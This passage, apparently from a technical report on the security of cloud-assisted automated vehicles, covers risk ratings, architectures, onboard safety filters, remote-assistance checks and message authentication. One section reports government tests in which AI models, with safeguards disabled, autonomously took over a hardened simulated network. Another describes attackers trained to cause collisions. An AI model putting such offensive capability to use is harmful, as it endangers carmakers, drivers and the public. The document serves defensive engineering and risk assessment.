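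Reach can also change the type of harm. A false charging command sent to one car inconveniences its owner, but if an attacker stops 50,000 cars from charging at 7 kilowatts each, the load on the electricity grid drops by 350 megawatts at once. A delivery company can send a replacement for one van with an empty battery, but not for its whole fleet on the same morning.

Some organisations raise the impact rating by one level when an attack can reach many vehicles. The van's energy setting would then go from moderate to major impact, and its risk value with no check in place would go from 3 to 4. Remote steering would not change, because its risk value is already 5 for a single car. A separate entry for the largest number of vehicles that one successful attack could affect is more informative and lets a reader distinguish a stolen vehicle key from a stolen server key.

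The numbers in the three-function table are less certain than they look. If the analyst classed knowledge of the command interface as confidential instead of restricted, the back-end path would score 17 points instead of 13. Feasibility would drop to medium, and the unchecked risk values would fall from 3, 5 and 5 to 2, 4 and 4. The moderate rating for a car that waits for advice assumes the car is on a city street. In the fast lane of an expressway, the rating should be severe, which would raise the risk from 3 to 5.

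Simulated attacks can reduce the guesswork about impact, but the feasibility of an attack is harder to measure. A test team can prove that an attack path exists by breaking in, but failing to break in doesn't prove that there is none, because the team may have missed a path or run out of time. Assessors should therefore record the reason for every rating and show which ratings would change the treatment of the risk if they were one level higher.

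### Has AI made back-end attacks easier?

Time and expertise account for up to 27 points on the feasibility scale, and AI models can now supply much of both. The most relevant evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over its target in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

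Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Several of those conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody, human or AI, responded to the intrusion, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords in memory, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models in effect started with a foothold in the network.

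The models had no internet access or human guidance, which makes the result a cautious measure of what they can do. The institute describes it as a lower bound on their abilities.

The simulated company also differed from a carmaker's back end in that it ran on its own premises, lacked the cloud login services that most organisations use, and had no real users. The test most closely resembles an attack by someone who is already inside a carmaker's office network and wants to reach the systems that build and sign vehicle software. It provides less evidence about an inference server at a cloud provider, and none about the web permission flaws that exposed Kia and Subaru.

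Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult class. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in real attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. Carmakers' back ends have had many basic flaws, and Martin adds that most of the AI models that reached real systems during tests last summer got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

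AI models can change a rating drastically. Suppose an analyst assumed that an intruder with a foothold would need six months (17 points), expert skill (6) and restricted knowledge (3) to take control of the signing system. The total is 26, which means very low feasibility. If an AI model lets a proficient person do this in a week, the total falls to 7 and feasibility becomes high. For a severe impact, the risk value then rises from 2 to 5, although the vehicle has not changed.

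The choice between the two ratings depends on who can use such a model without safeguards. OpenAI restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, according to Thesis9. Models that anyone can download trailed the leading ones in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the AI Security Institute later measured a narrower gap. It also warned that downloadable models may take longer to match the most recent jumps. Even a two-year delay would be short compared with the life of a car.

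The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in the headline summary of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A carmaker should therefore rate each software path twice, once for an attacker using today's publicly available tools and once for an attacker with an unrestricted model as capable as Astra. If attackers gain such a model, the carmaker can strengthen a server within weeks, but it cannot easily add a processor or a sensor to cars it has already sold, so decisions about onboard hardware should use the harsher rating now.

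AI helps much less with attacks that need someone at the roadside, because a person who wants to dazzle a camera or jam a radio link must still go to each location. By making software attacks easier, AI therefore shifts the balance of risk towards the back end, where one successful attack also reaches the most vehicles.

### Attacker positions in five architectures

The choice of architecture decides which of the nine attacker positions can affect a driving function at all.

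| Architecture | Positions it removes | Positions it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on board | Radio path, back-end interface, inference server, return path | Sensor, in-vehicle network, training before production |
| Cloud training, onboard execution | Inference server, return path, and the radio path as a way to disrupt a trip | Sensor, in-vehicle network; adds the telematics unit, back-end uploads and the update pipeline |
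| Remote advice | None | All positions on the cloud path, but limited to advice that the car accepts |
| Split model | None | The same positions, plus tampering with the intermediate data between the two halves |
| Full remote control | The driving model in the car, as a target for theft or tampering | All positions on the cloud path, each with direct influence on motion |

Any of these designs that accepts data from other vehicles can receive false data from a vehicle with valid credentials, whether the policy runs in the car or on a server.

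The first row applies only if the car's other connections cannot reach the driving system, as the Jeep's infotainment system could. A fully onboard design also gets no remote updates, so the maker cannot repair a security flaw until the owner visits a workshop, and many owners will not do so for months.

Training a controller in the cloud but running it onboard gives up some of that isolation in exchange for faster repairs. To harm a moving car through this channel, an attacker must first get a bad model past the maker's tests and signatures, which gives defenders time they would not have against a live command. But a poisoned release that gets through can still reach the entire fleet.

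If a vehicle accepts remote advice, an attacker at any point on the cloud path can influence it, so the onboard check has to contain any damage. Robotaxis with human advisers already work this way.

In a split model, the early layers of a neural network run in the car and the later ones on a server. The car sends the server features, which are lists of numbers that people cannot interpret, so it is difficult to write a plausibility check for them. False features could change where objects appear to be, as in the attacks on shared perception. The maker must also release matching versions of both halves, because a new server half could incorrectly process features from a car that still runs the old version.

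Full remote control has some security advantages. The maker can replace a faulty policy in minutes, monitor every decision in one place, and keep the model's weights away from people who could take a car apart to extract them. But an attacker who breaks in can move the vehicle directly, and someone who can only delay messages also becomes dangerous.

### The economic case for the cloud

Cost is the best argument for accepting some of this exposure. Vision-language-action models combine perception, reasoning in words and path planning in one large network. Parsa and colleagues put the onboard hardware for such a model at up to $8,500 per vehicle per year, compared with $400 for a compact driving model. A private car is parked for about 95% of the day, and other cars can use a server during that time.

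The study compares three ways of dividing the large model, according to what the car sends:

| Data sent to the cloud | Upload rate | Share of the computing power still needed on board |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 100 Mbit/s | 0.2% |
| Features from the early layers | 25 Mbit/s | 18% |
| Compact queries about the scene | 3 Mbit/s | 97% |

Sending raw data overloads the mobile network in dense traffic, and sending queries saves almost no hardware. Sending features is usually the best compromise if it meets the time limit.

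That limit is 100 milliseconds if the cloud's answer steers the car in the current planning cycle. On 2025 hardware, the large model misses it before the network adds any delay, mainly because of the way it generates its output. It produces 16 pieces of reasoning and 17 steps of a path one after another, and the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again for each of them:

(16 × 15.6 GB + 17 × 22.9 GB) ÷ 5,600 GB per second ≈ 114 milliseconds

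With sensing, encoding, the remaining computation and the final onboard step, the minimum is 132 to 164 milliseconds. A faster mobile network would not reduce this, but the obstacle is probably temporary. Storing the weights with half as many bits would cut the 114 milliseconds to about 57, and a model that generates the whole path at once would take even less time. Even without these changes, Parsa and colleagues expect the minimum to fall below 100 milliseconds in 2027.

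For the large model, none of the 432 combinations of network, workload and fleet size meets the 100-millisecond limit in 2026, but 293 meet the 300-millisecond limit for slower planning. The longer limit applies only if the vehicle has an onboard fallback, and the cost comparison leaves out the hardware for it. This may matter little financially, because using the $400 compact model as the fallback would cost less than 5% of the $8,500 that the maker hopes to avoid. However, the study does not test whether the compact model is good enough for that role.

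A fallback is necessary even if nobody attacks the system. The study's design allows one late decision in 100,000. At ten decisions per second, a car could have one every 2.8 hours. If 1% of New York City's registered vehicles used the service and 45% of those were on the road, there could be about one late decision every second across the city. This calculation assumes that the delays are independent and that there is no attacker. An attacker would cause many late decisions at once. A typical site has only 15% to 25% more processors than its average load requires, so an attacker with enough valid accounts might use up the spare capacity with false requests.

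Parsa and colleagues recommend that regulators require an onboard fallback, and suggest either a complete compact model or the design that sends only queries. The second option still needs a server to finish each decision, so it helps when the connection is slow, but only a complete onboard model protects a car that has lost access to the cloud.

### A decision rule for each function

The economic case supports cloud help for a car that can already drive safely without it. Whether a particular function may use such help depends on four tests, which the analyst should apply to that function alone:

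1. Cut the connection at the worst moment and leave it off. The vehicle must finish its trip or reach a minimal risk condition using only what it has on board.
2. Let an attacker choose any output that the vehicle would accept, as late as it would accept it. The result must not injure anyone.
3. Send the worst accepted output to every connected vehicle at once. The combined effect on traffic, customers and the electricity grid must be tolerable.
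4. Compare the function with the best version that runs entirely on board. The measured benefit must justify the cost of the extra defences.

If a function fails the first test, it needs a better fallback. If it fails the second, the maker should narrow what the vehicle accepts, for example by turning a command into a suggestion that the car checks, and then repeat the test. If it fails the third, the maker should limit how many vehicles can receive a change at once, using something the attacker would not also control to enforce the limit. A function that still fails any of the first three tests should run on board. If a function fails only the fourth, relying on the cloud is safe enough but has no benefit.

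The first three tests exclude the likelihood of an attack because feasibility ratings can change by several levels within the life of a car, as the AI results suggest, while the harm from a given false command stays roughly the same. Risk values are still useful for deciding how much to spend on the functions that pass.

The van's trip length passes if the van limits the values it accepts and those limits leave every vehicle enough charge to finish its round. Lane-change advice passes only if the car can confirm with its own sensors that the lane is free, and can stop waiting and park by itself when no advice comes. Remote steering on public roads fails the first two tests unless the car has a complete driving system that can overrule the server. Remote steering could pass on a closed factory route if barriers keep people away and a car that loses its connection stops before it reaches anything.

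## Check remote commands inside the vehicle before acting on them

A vehicle that takes speeds or manoeuvres from a server needs a way to refuse bad ones, because an intruder on that server can send them on time and with a valid signature. The vehicle should therefore treat each remote command as a proposal. Simpler onboard logic compares the proposal with what the vehicle's own sensors measure, then accepts, limits or rejects it. This check can stop a dangerous speed whether it comes from an intruder, a poisoned model or a programming error, so it doesn't need to identify the cause.

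### Simple logic that can overrule a complex controller

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and they used it in aircraft and industrial machinery long before cars had learned controllers. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but whose behaviour can't be proven for every situation, with a simple one that performs less well but is small enough to analyse completely. A monitor checks the complex controller's commands and must switch to the simple controller while the simple controller can still bring the system back to safety, before a collision becomes unavoidable.

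A safety filter adjusts commands instead of switching controllers. It looks for the command closest to the proposed one that meets the safety limits, so it leaves a safe command unchanged and changes an unsafe one only as much as necessary. Both methods work because checking a command can be much easier than choosing the best one. For example, finding the most economical speed for a hilly road takes a lengthy optimisation, but checking whether that speed would bring the car too close to the one in front takes only a few measurements and one line of arithmetic.

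Upper and lower limits on the trip length would be enough for the delivery van. Suppose the van's own route plan shows a round of 50 miles, and the van accepts only trip lengths from 50 to 55 miles. If an attacker sends 55, the rule that starts the engine uses a target charge of 18% at the end of the round instead of 10%. The loss is minor, since the van burns only enough extra fuel to generate about 8% of a full battery. The limits also prevent the genuine policy from setting a trip length below 50 miles on a day when the van is using little energy. The route plan must come from a source the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker could change the limits too.

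### Deriving an upper limit on speed

*Safe eco-cruise control for connected vehicles against trained cyber attacks* (Mihály, Németh and Gáspár, 2022) presents a safety filter for a car that gets its target speed from the cloud. The server picks an economical speed based on the hills and speed limits ahead. The filter, which runs in the car, compares this speed with the car's own measurements of the cars around it, and an ordinary speed controller follows the filter's output. The server runs a conventional optimisation, but the filter would work the same way with a learned policy because it receives only the speed from the server.

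The filter predicts the gap to the car ahead a short time T from now. In the formulas below, d is the present gap, v the car's own speed, a its acceleration, v_p the speed of the car ahead and a_p that car's acceleration:

gap after T = d + v_p × T + ½ × a_p × T² − v × T − ½ × a × T²

The predicted gap must be at least d_safe, the required distance. A radar or camera can measure d and v_p well, but measurements of a_p are noisy. The filter therefore assumes that the car ahead is braking as hard as it is ever likely to, at a_min, which is a negative number. Solving for the car's own acceleration gives:

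a ≤ a_min + 2(v_p − v) ÷ T + 2(d − d_safe) ÷ T²

After time T the car's speed will be v + a × T, so the highest speed the filter can accept is:

upper limit = a_min × T + 2v_p − v + 2(d − d_safe) ÷ T

In their first simulation, Mihály and colleagues set a_min to −3 metres per second squared and T to 0.5 seconds. The required distance is whatever the car covers in 2 seconds, with a minimum of 3 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), d_safe is 50 metres. An attacker in the cloud now demands 50 metres per second:

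| Gap to the car ahead | Upper limit | Speed that the car adopts as its target |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 63.5 m/s | 50 m/s |
| 52 m | 31.5 m/s | 31.5 m/s |
| 50 m | 23.5 m/s | 23.5 m/s |
| 48 m | 15.5 m/s | 15.5 m/s |

At 60 metres the false speed satisfies the distance limit, so a separate rule that keeps the target speed within a set range around the speed limit has to reject it. The distance limit would also tighten quickly as the car accelerated, because d_safe grows by 2 metres for every extra metre per second.

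The filter barely restricts the car in steady traffic. The car can hold 25 metres per second at any gap above 50.4 metres, only about 40 centimetres more than the required distance. Below that gap, the filter makes the car slow abruptly. If the gap is 2 metres short, the car has to slow from 25 to 15.5 metres per second in half a second. That would take a deceleration of 19 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so in practice the car would brake as hard as its speed controller allows.

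The cause is the short prediction time, T. When T is 0.5 seconds, each metre of error in the measured gap changes the limit by 4 metres per second, so ordinary radar noise could make the target speed fluctuate. When T is 2 seconds, the same error changes the limit by only 1 metre per second, and a gap of 48 metres requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. But the car would then need a steady gap of 56 metres, because it must allow for two seconds of braking by the car ahead.

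Looking only half a second ahead can also make the car brake too late. Suppose the car approaches a stationary queue at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The formula lets it hold that speed until the queue is 75 metres away, but on a wet road where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop. A maker that uses this filter should therefore add a second condition that compares the gap with the car's stopping distance on the current road surface.

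### The car behind

A hostile server can also cause a rear-end collision by making the car slow down suddenly. Mihály and colleagues therefore include a lower limit on speed, based on the gap to the car behind. Let d_f be that gap, v_f the following car's speed and a_max the strongest acceleration expected of it. The same steps as before give:

lower limit = a_max × T + 2v_f − v + 2(d_safe − d_f) ÷ T

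Unlike this formula, the published one adds the car's own speed where it should subtract it and subtracts the acceleration term where it should add it, presumably because of a misprint. For three cars travelling at 25 metres per second with gaps of 50 metres, and with the paper's a_max of 2 metres per second squared, the published formula gives a minimum speed of 74 metres per second (266 km/h). The corrected formula gives 26 metres per second.

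Even the corrected limit causes a problem. In this example the car may drive at no more than 23.5 metres per second because of the car ahead, and at no less than 26 because of the car behind. No speed satisfies both. If all three cars travel at the same speed, a solution exists only when:

d + d_f ≥ 2 × d_safe + ½ × (a_max − a_min) × T²

With these settings, the two gaps must add up to at least 100.6 metres. Drivers on a busy motorway often leave much less than that, so the conflict would be common. A driver following 25 metres behind would raise the lower limit to 126 metres per second.

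The published method treats both limits as binding and doesn't rank them, so a maker has to decide which one gives way when they conflict. The lower limit should give way, because the driver behind can also brake, but only the car itself can keep its distance from the car ahead. A compromise between the limits would let anyone following closely force the car nearer to the one in front.

### An attacker trained to cause collisions

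Mihály and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation of three automated cars following a lead car, against attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Each follower had its own attacker, which sent it a false speed between 0 and 50 metres per second. The attacker received the follower's speed, the speed of the car behind, and the speed differences between the follower and both neighbours. As printed, the attacker's reward is the smaller of the gaps ahead of and behind the follower, which would teach it to avoid collisions. The trained attackers did cause crashes, so a minus sign is probably missing.

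The attackers trained with the filter switched on, so they could look for weaknesses in it. This makes the test stronger than the team's earlier one, which used randomly chosen false speeds.

| Lead car's speed | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planned by the economical cruise control | The first follower hit the lead car in under 10 seconds | No collision |
| Recorded on the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles | The first follower hit the lead car in under 5 seconds | No collision, but two followers stopped |

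In the run with recorded speeds, the second and third followers stopped after about 10 seconds, with the minimum 3 metres between cars. The first follower drove on behind the lead car, so the second follower didn't need to stop for traffic ahead. The attackers failed to cause a crash but blocked a lane.

These results are a good argument for the filter, but they don't prove that it prevents every collision. Mihály and colleagues describe several runs with recorded speeds but report only one in detail, and for that run they had to raise both the assumed braking and the assumed acceleration to 10 metres per second squared. A learned attacker that fails to get past the filter may have trained too little. Only the speed command was false, and the filter received correct distances and speeds throughout.

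### Checking a recommended lane change

A filter can always replace a dangerous speed with a lower one, but it can't adjust a lane change in the same way, so the car has to accept or reject it. Ma and colleagues built a series of checks for this decision into their simulated car, which asks the cloud for help at roadworks.

The car discards advice if the cloud model reports a confidence below 0.60. It also discards advice older than its own time limit or the validity period sent with the reply, whichever is shorter. Before a lane change, it confirms that the target lane exists, runs in the same direction, and is clear for 20 metres ahead and 10 metres behind. It makes the change at no more than 4 metres per second (14 km/h) and ends the manoeuvre within 8 seconds. The onboard model can block a lane change if it detects a moving hazard. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes fully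 if an obstacle is within 5 metres or less than 1.5 seconds away.

In the main experiment, the car with selective cloud advice completed all 40 tasks, and the car without the cloud completed 30, failing only at the ten lane closures. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. Nobody attacked the system, and the published results don't show how often the checks rejected advice or whether those rejections were correct. No run ended in a crash, but emergency braking intervened in 5 of the 40 runs with selective advice and in 11 of the 40 without the cloud. The braking used exact positions and speeds from the simulator, and the lane positions and the check for free space also relied on simulator data. A real car would have to estimate all of this from its sensors, and would sometimes get it wrong.

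### Which checks survive a hostile cloud

If an attacker controls the cloud, any value that the cloud reports about itself is worthless as a safeguard. Sorting Ma and colleagues' checks by the source of their data shows which ones would still work:

| Check | Source of the value | Effect against a hostile cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.60 | The cloud model's own estimate | None, because the attacker can report 1.0 |
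| Validity period | The cloud, with a maximum set by the car | The maximum still applies |
| Age of the advice | A clock | Works only if the car measures the time itself |
| Free space in the target lane | Onboard sensing and map | Works if both are correct |
| Limits on speed and duration | Values stored in the car | Work |
| Onboard veto and emergency braking | Onboard sensing | Work for hazards that the car detects |

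The confidence score has some value against unintentional errors, although nobody has calibrated it. Ma and colleagues did not establish that advice with a score of 0.9 is right 90% of the time. The score should not be relied on at all as a defence against attack.

The car can do the age check without relying on the cloud's clock. It puts a fresh random number in each request, records when it sent the request, and accepts only a reply that contains the same number. If the reply arrives 3 seconds later, the car treats the images it is based on as at least 3 seconds old, whatever timestamp the cloud supplies. This prevents an attacker in the cloud from passing off an old reply as a new one, though the attacker can still give bad advice.

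The check for free space would be weaker than it seems because it requires 10 metres behind the car but, as described, does not account for how fast another vehicle is approaching. If the car changes lanes while travelling at 4 metres per second, and a vehicle 11 metres behind in the target lane is doing 50 km/h, that vehicle would reach the car in about 1.1 seconds. The car's emergency braking would not help because the other vehicle is behind it. The check should therefore use the time until the other vehicle arrives as well as the distance.

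Each request includes camera images and a list of the lane changes that the onboard geometry check currently allows, so an attacker would know which advice the car would accept. The list helps an uncompromised model avoid suggesting lane changes that the check would reject, but an attacker could use it to pick the most harmful manoeuvre that will pass. Leaving out the list would make this a little harder, but the car would reject more advice.

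The car should also ignore the cloud for the rest of the trip after a set number of rejected proposals. Suppose the checks wrongly accept one in every 100 dangerous proposals, and the car requests advice every 3 seconds, as Ma and colleagues' car can while a hazard persists. Without a limit, an attacker would succeed after about 5 minutes on average. With a limit of three rejections, the attacker's chance of success on that trip would be about 3%. Some advice from an uncompromised cloud will also be rejected, because traffic moves while the cloud computes its response, so the maker needs to measure the normal rejection rate before setting the limit.

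These limits don't help if an attacker can change them. If the maker can adjust the 4-metre-per-second limit from its back end, so can anyone who breaks into that back end. The limits should change only through a software update signed with offline keys, and the component that receives remote commands should not be able to write to the code that enforces the limits.

### What robotaxi companies say about rejecting bad advice

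The best available evidence on how such checks work on real roads comes from remote assistance. The advice comes from a person instead of a model, but the vehicle must still decide whether to act on it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their vehicles use remote staff, and all seven answered.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told the senator that Aurora's driverless trucks would not accept unsafe recommendations. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox made similar claims in letters published with Interiano's. Motional describes the most useful version of the check, in which the vehicle reassesses its surroundings at the moment it carries out a manoeuvre. This protects against advice that was right when given but wrong by the time it arrived. Waymo says it tests whether every software release rejects unsafe path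 suggestions.

Tesla differs because its staff can also drive the car for short distances as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. The car must be stationary before they begin, and it checks the connection quality and its own condition. Remote driving needs onboard limits like these. At 10 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 1.3 metres, though it can still injure someone directly in front of it. Tesla's letter doesn't mention whether automatic emergency braking stays active while a person is driving remotely. Waymo has a more restricted tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

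The companies also reported how long data take to travel between vehicle and assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects the figures:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres in the Philippines (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to assistant, 80 ms back |
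| Zoox | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

The senator's staff argue that this range shows each company setting its own safety threshold, and they cite research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is relevant to Tesla's direct control but less so to advice, because the person takes much longer to think than the network takes to transmit. Waymo says an answer takes seconds on average. At 50 km/h a car travels 42 metres in 3 seconds, so its ability to recheck the scene matters more than saving 100 milliseconds on the network.

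These are all the companies' descriptions of their own systems. None of the letters gives the number of unsafe suggestions vehicles received or the share they rejected. Waymo commissioned an outside audit of its remote assistance in 2025, but by the company's account it examined training, working practices and whether the staff's role counted as assistance or driving, which is different from testing whether the car rejects dangerous advice.

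### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car followed bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m. in Austin, Texas, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

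The senator's staff concluded that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances, and asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely explanation, because the car was standing still when it sent its question, the assistant was in the United States, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off. Human error, a poor image or a badly designed question would fit the known facts better. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-2026, so the cause remains open.

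The car's path was apparently clear, so a check for collisions would have passed, and the case doesn't show that the car would have accepted advice to hit something. The danger was that a child might step out from the far side of the bus, which is the reason for the law. The assistant gave the car a fact about the scene, and the car used it to decide that the law allowed it to go. Someone who had taken over an assistant's account could have given the same answer with the same result.

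A car can protect itself by accepting at once any remote answer that makes it more cautious, but checking with its own sensors before accepting one that releases it from a stop. Ma and colleagues' car has a similar rule for hazards that its own model detects. After such a stop, the model must detect a clear road three times in a row before the car cancels the stop. In Austin, requiring a sensor check would have kept the car waiting until its cameras showed that the stop arms had folded away, whatever the assistant said.

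The drawback is that the car can no longer get help with its own false alarms. If it mistakes a parked bus for one that is loading children, it will block the lane until the bus leaves. A maker could let a second assistant confirm the first one's answer before the car moves. That would catch many honest mistakes but give little protection against an intruder who controls the assistance system and can answer for both.

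### When the onboard logic misunderstands the rule

Letting the vehicle make the final decision helps only if its software interprets the situation correctly, and Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses even before the Austin case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. The defect was in the onboard software, and Waymo updated all the affected vehicles.

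The update apparently did not solve the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a query into the vehicles in November 2026 to check whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update. One of these later violations was the Austin case, in which the remote answer played a part. The public figures don't show how many of the others involved remote assistance.

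Distance and speed are easy to check because the same physics applies everywhere. The meaning of a stop arm, a police officer's gesture or a row of cones depends on law and context, and recognising it often takes a learned model. A check that needs such a model is too complex for engineers to analyse completely. They can still write a short list of situations in which no remote message may release a stop, such as school bus signals, a closed railway crossing or a police officer in the road, but the list works only if the car recognises each situation.

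Roadworks present the same difficulty. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. If a car doesn't recognise that a lane is closed, its onboard check may detect an empty lane and approve a remote suggestion to enter it. Ma and colleagues' car also gained most from cloud advice at lane closures, so a vehicle may be least able to judge the advice in the situations where it most needs it.

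### Commands to stop

Most onboard checks treat slowing down as safe and accept almost any command to slow down. An attacker can therefore stop the car, as happened to two cars on the freeway in Mihály and colleagues' simulations. Their filter's lower limit on speed protects the car behind from a sudden slowdown but doesn't prevent one gradual enough for that car to match.

A car can check whether a command to stop is justified, just as it does for a command to accelerate. If its own sensors show a clear road and the server commands a speed much lower than that of the surrounding traffic, the car could limit the reduction to, say, 20% of its current speed. It should still follow a command to pull over, but find a safe place first, so that at worst it ends up parked rather than stopped in a live lane. The maker sometimes needs to stop cars suddenly, for instance after discovering a dangerous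 fault in the fleet. It could do so with a separate emergency command that requires approval by two people and a key that the ordinary command service doesn't hold.

Caution inside the car can cause needless stops even without an attack. When Ma and colleagues tested their system on connections of differing quality, the version with selective advice failed 13 of 60 runs. In nine of these, the car made all or most of the lane change but did not get past the closure within 30 seconds, often because its onboard model still classed the roadworks as a hazard. A rule that is slow to release a stop would have helped beside the school bus, but here it kept the car from passing the closure. The maker therefore has to set the release conditions separately for each kind of hazard.

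### Sensors shared by the driver and the check

A check can't catch an error that it also makes. Suppose the main driving system and the check each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, both miss it once in a million encounters. If one in ten of the main system's misses has a cause that also makes the check miss, such as glare on a shared camera, both miss it about once in 10,000 encounters, which is about 100 times as often, even though each system's own miss rate is unchanged.

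An attacker would look for a single cause that makes both the remote command and the onboard check wrong. Mihály and colleagues' filter reduces a false speed command of 50 metres per second to 23.5 when the gap is 50 metres. If the attacker also makes the radar report 60 metres, the limit rises to 63.5 metres per second and the false command passes. Attacking the cloud and the radar together is much harder than attacking either alone, since attacking the radar usually requires someone near the car. But a single misleading scene defeats both the remote policy and the check if the same camera supplies the policy's images and the check's measurements.

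The check therefore needs at least one sensor of a different type, such as a radar alongside a camera, and should compare the two before it permits anything risky. If their measurements of the gap differ, it can use the smaller one. It should not use data from other vehicles to approve a manoeuvre, because a false object position could then pass from shared perception into the check. Such data could still make the car more cautious about a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, but each false report would then cause some unnecessary braking.

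## Secure the links, test the system and judge whether it is ready

Onboard checks will miss some false commands, so a maker should also reduce the number that reach those checks. Message authentication can do this for most of the positions an attacker could take along the data path. The maker then has to test what an attacker can still do.

### From the battery's computer to the inference service

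Link encryption protects the delivery van's charge level only between modem and server. To cover the rest of the path, the battery's computer can authenticate each reading all the way to the inference service, the program that runs the remote policy:

1. In the factory, a security chip in the battery's computer generates a private key that never leaves the chip. The maker certifies the matching public key.
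2. When the van starts, the battery's computer and the inference service send each other fresh random numbers. Each signs the number it receives, along with the data they exchange to agree on a temporary key for the trip. This is mutual authentication, because each side proves that it holds the right private key.
3. For every reading, the battery's computer raises a counter by one and calculates a message authentication code, or tag, a short number that only a holder of the trip key can produce.
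4. The telematics unit and the gateway forward the message. If either changes it, the tag no longer matches.
5. The inference service recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. It then checks the counter and the time.

The tag covers everything an attacker might want to change:

tag = MAC(trip key; van's identity, counter, time of measurement, charge level)

Commands sent back to the van need the same protection. The inference service tags the trip length together with the van's identity, an expiry time and the counter of the state it is replying to. The energy controller checks the tag itself instead of relying on the modem, and rejects a genuine reply if it was meant for another van or an earlier state.

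The gateway must not rescale the numbers or recompress camera images before the inference service has checked their tag, because either change would invalidate it. A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data, so makers often shorten the tag. An attacker guessing a 24-bit tag at random succeeds about once in 17 million attempts, which at 1,000 attempts per second takes less than five hours on average. The receiver should therefore raise an alarm after a few failed checks.

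### Counters and clocks

The counter prevents replay. If the inference service last accepted message 5,120, it rejects a recorded copy of message 4,980. It accepts gaps in the count because networks lose messages. If the counter restarted at zero, old recordings would become valid again unless the van and the service also agreed on a new key at each start.

The receiver needs to check both the counter and the time of measurement in each message. If an attacker delays every message by ten minutes, the messages still arrive in the right order, so the counter doesn't reveal the delay. The time of measurement does, but a time check alone would accept a copy resent within the permitted age.

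The van also needs a clock that an attacker cannot set. Satellite time is convenient, but an attacker can fake the signals. The van can instead send a random number to a time server, which signs and returns the number with the current time. The error is then no larger than the round-trip time, so the van can limit it by discarding slow replies. Between requests, a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day. That is harmless when measuring the length of a trip, but for a function that tolerates only 100 milliseconds of clock error, the van would have to request the time about every 80 minutes.

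### Which attacker positions each measure closes

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in protected hardware | Copying a key from a telematics unit or another vehicle | Misuse of the chip by whoever controls the computer around it |
| Mutual authentication between modem and server | False servers and false vehicles on the radio and network path | Both ends of the link |
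| Tags from sensing unit to inference service | False states from the in-vehicle network, the telematics unit or the gateway | A deceived sensor or a hostile inference server |
| Tags from inference service to onboard controller | False commands on the return path | A hostile inference server |
| Counters and trusted time | Replayed messages, and old data that appear fresh | Blocking, flooding, and delay just below the limit |
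| Permission checks for each vehicle at the back-end interface | One customer's account acting on another customer's car | A stolen employee login |
| V2V certificates | Outsiders without a valid key | Another vehicle with valid credentials |

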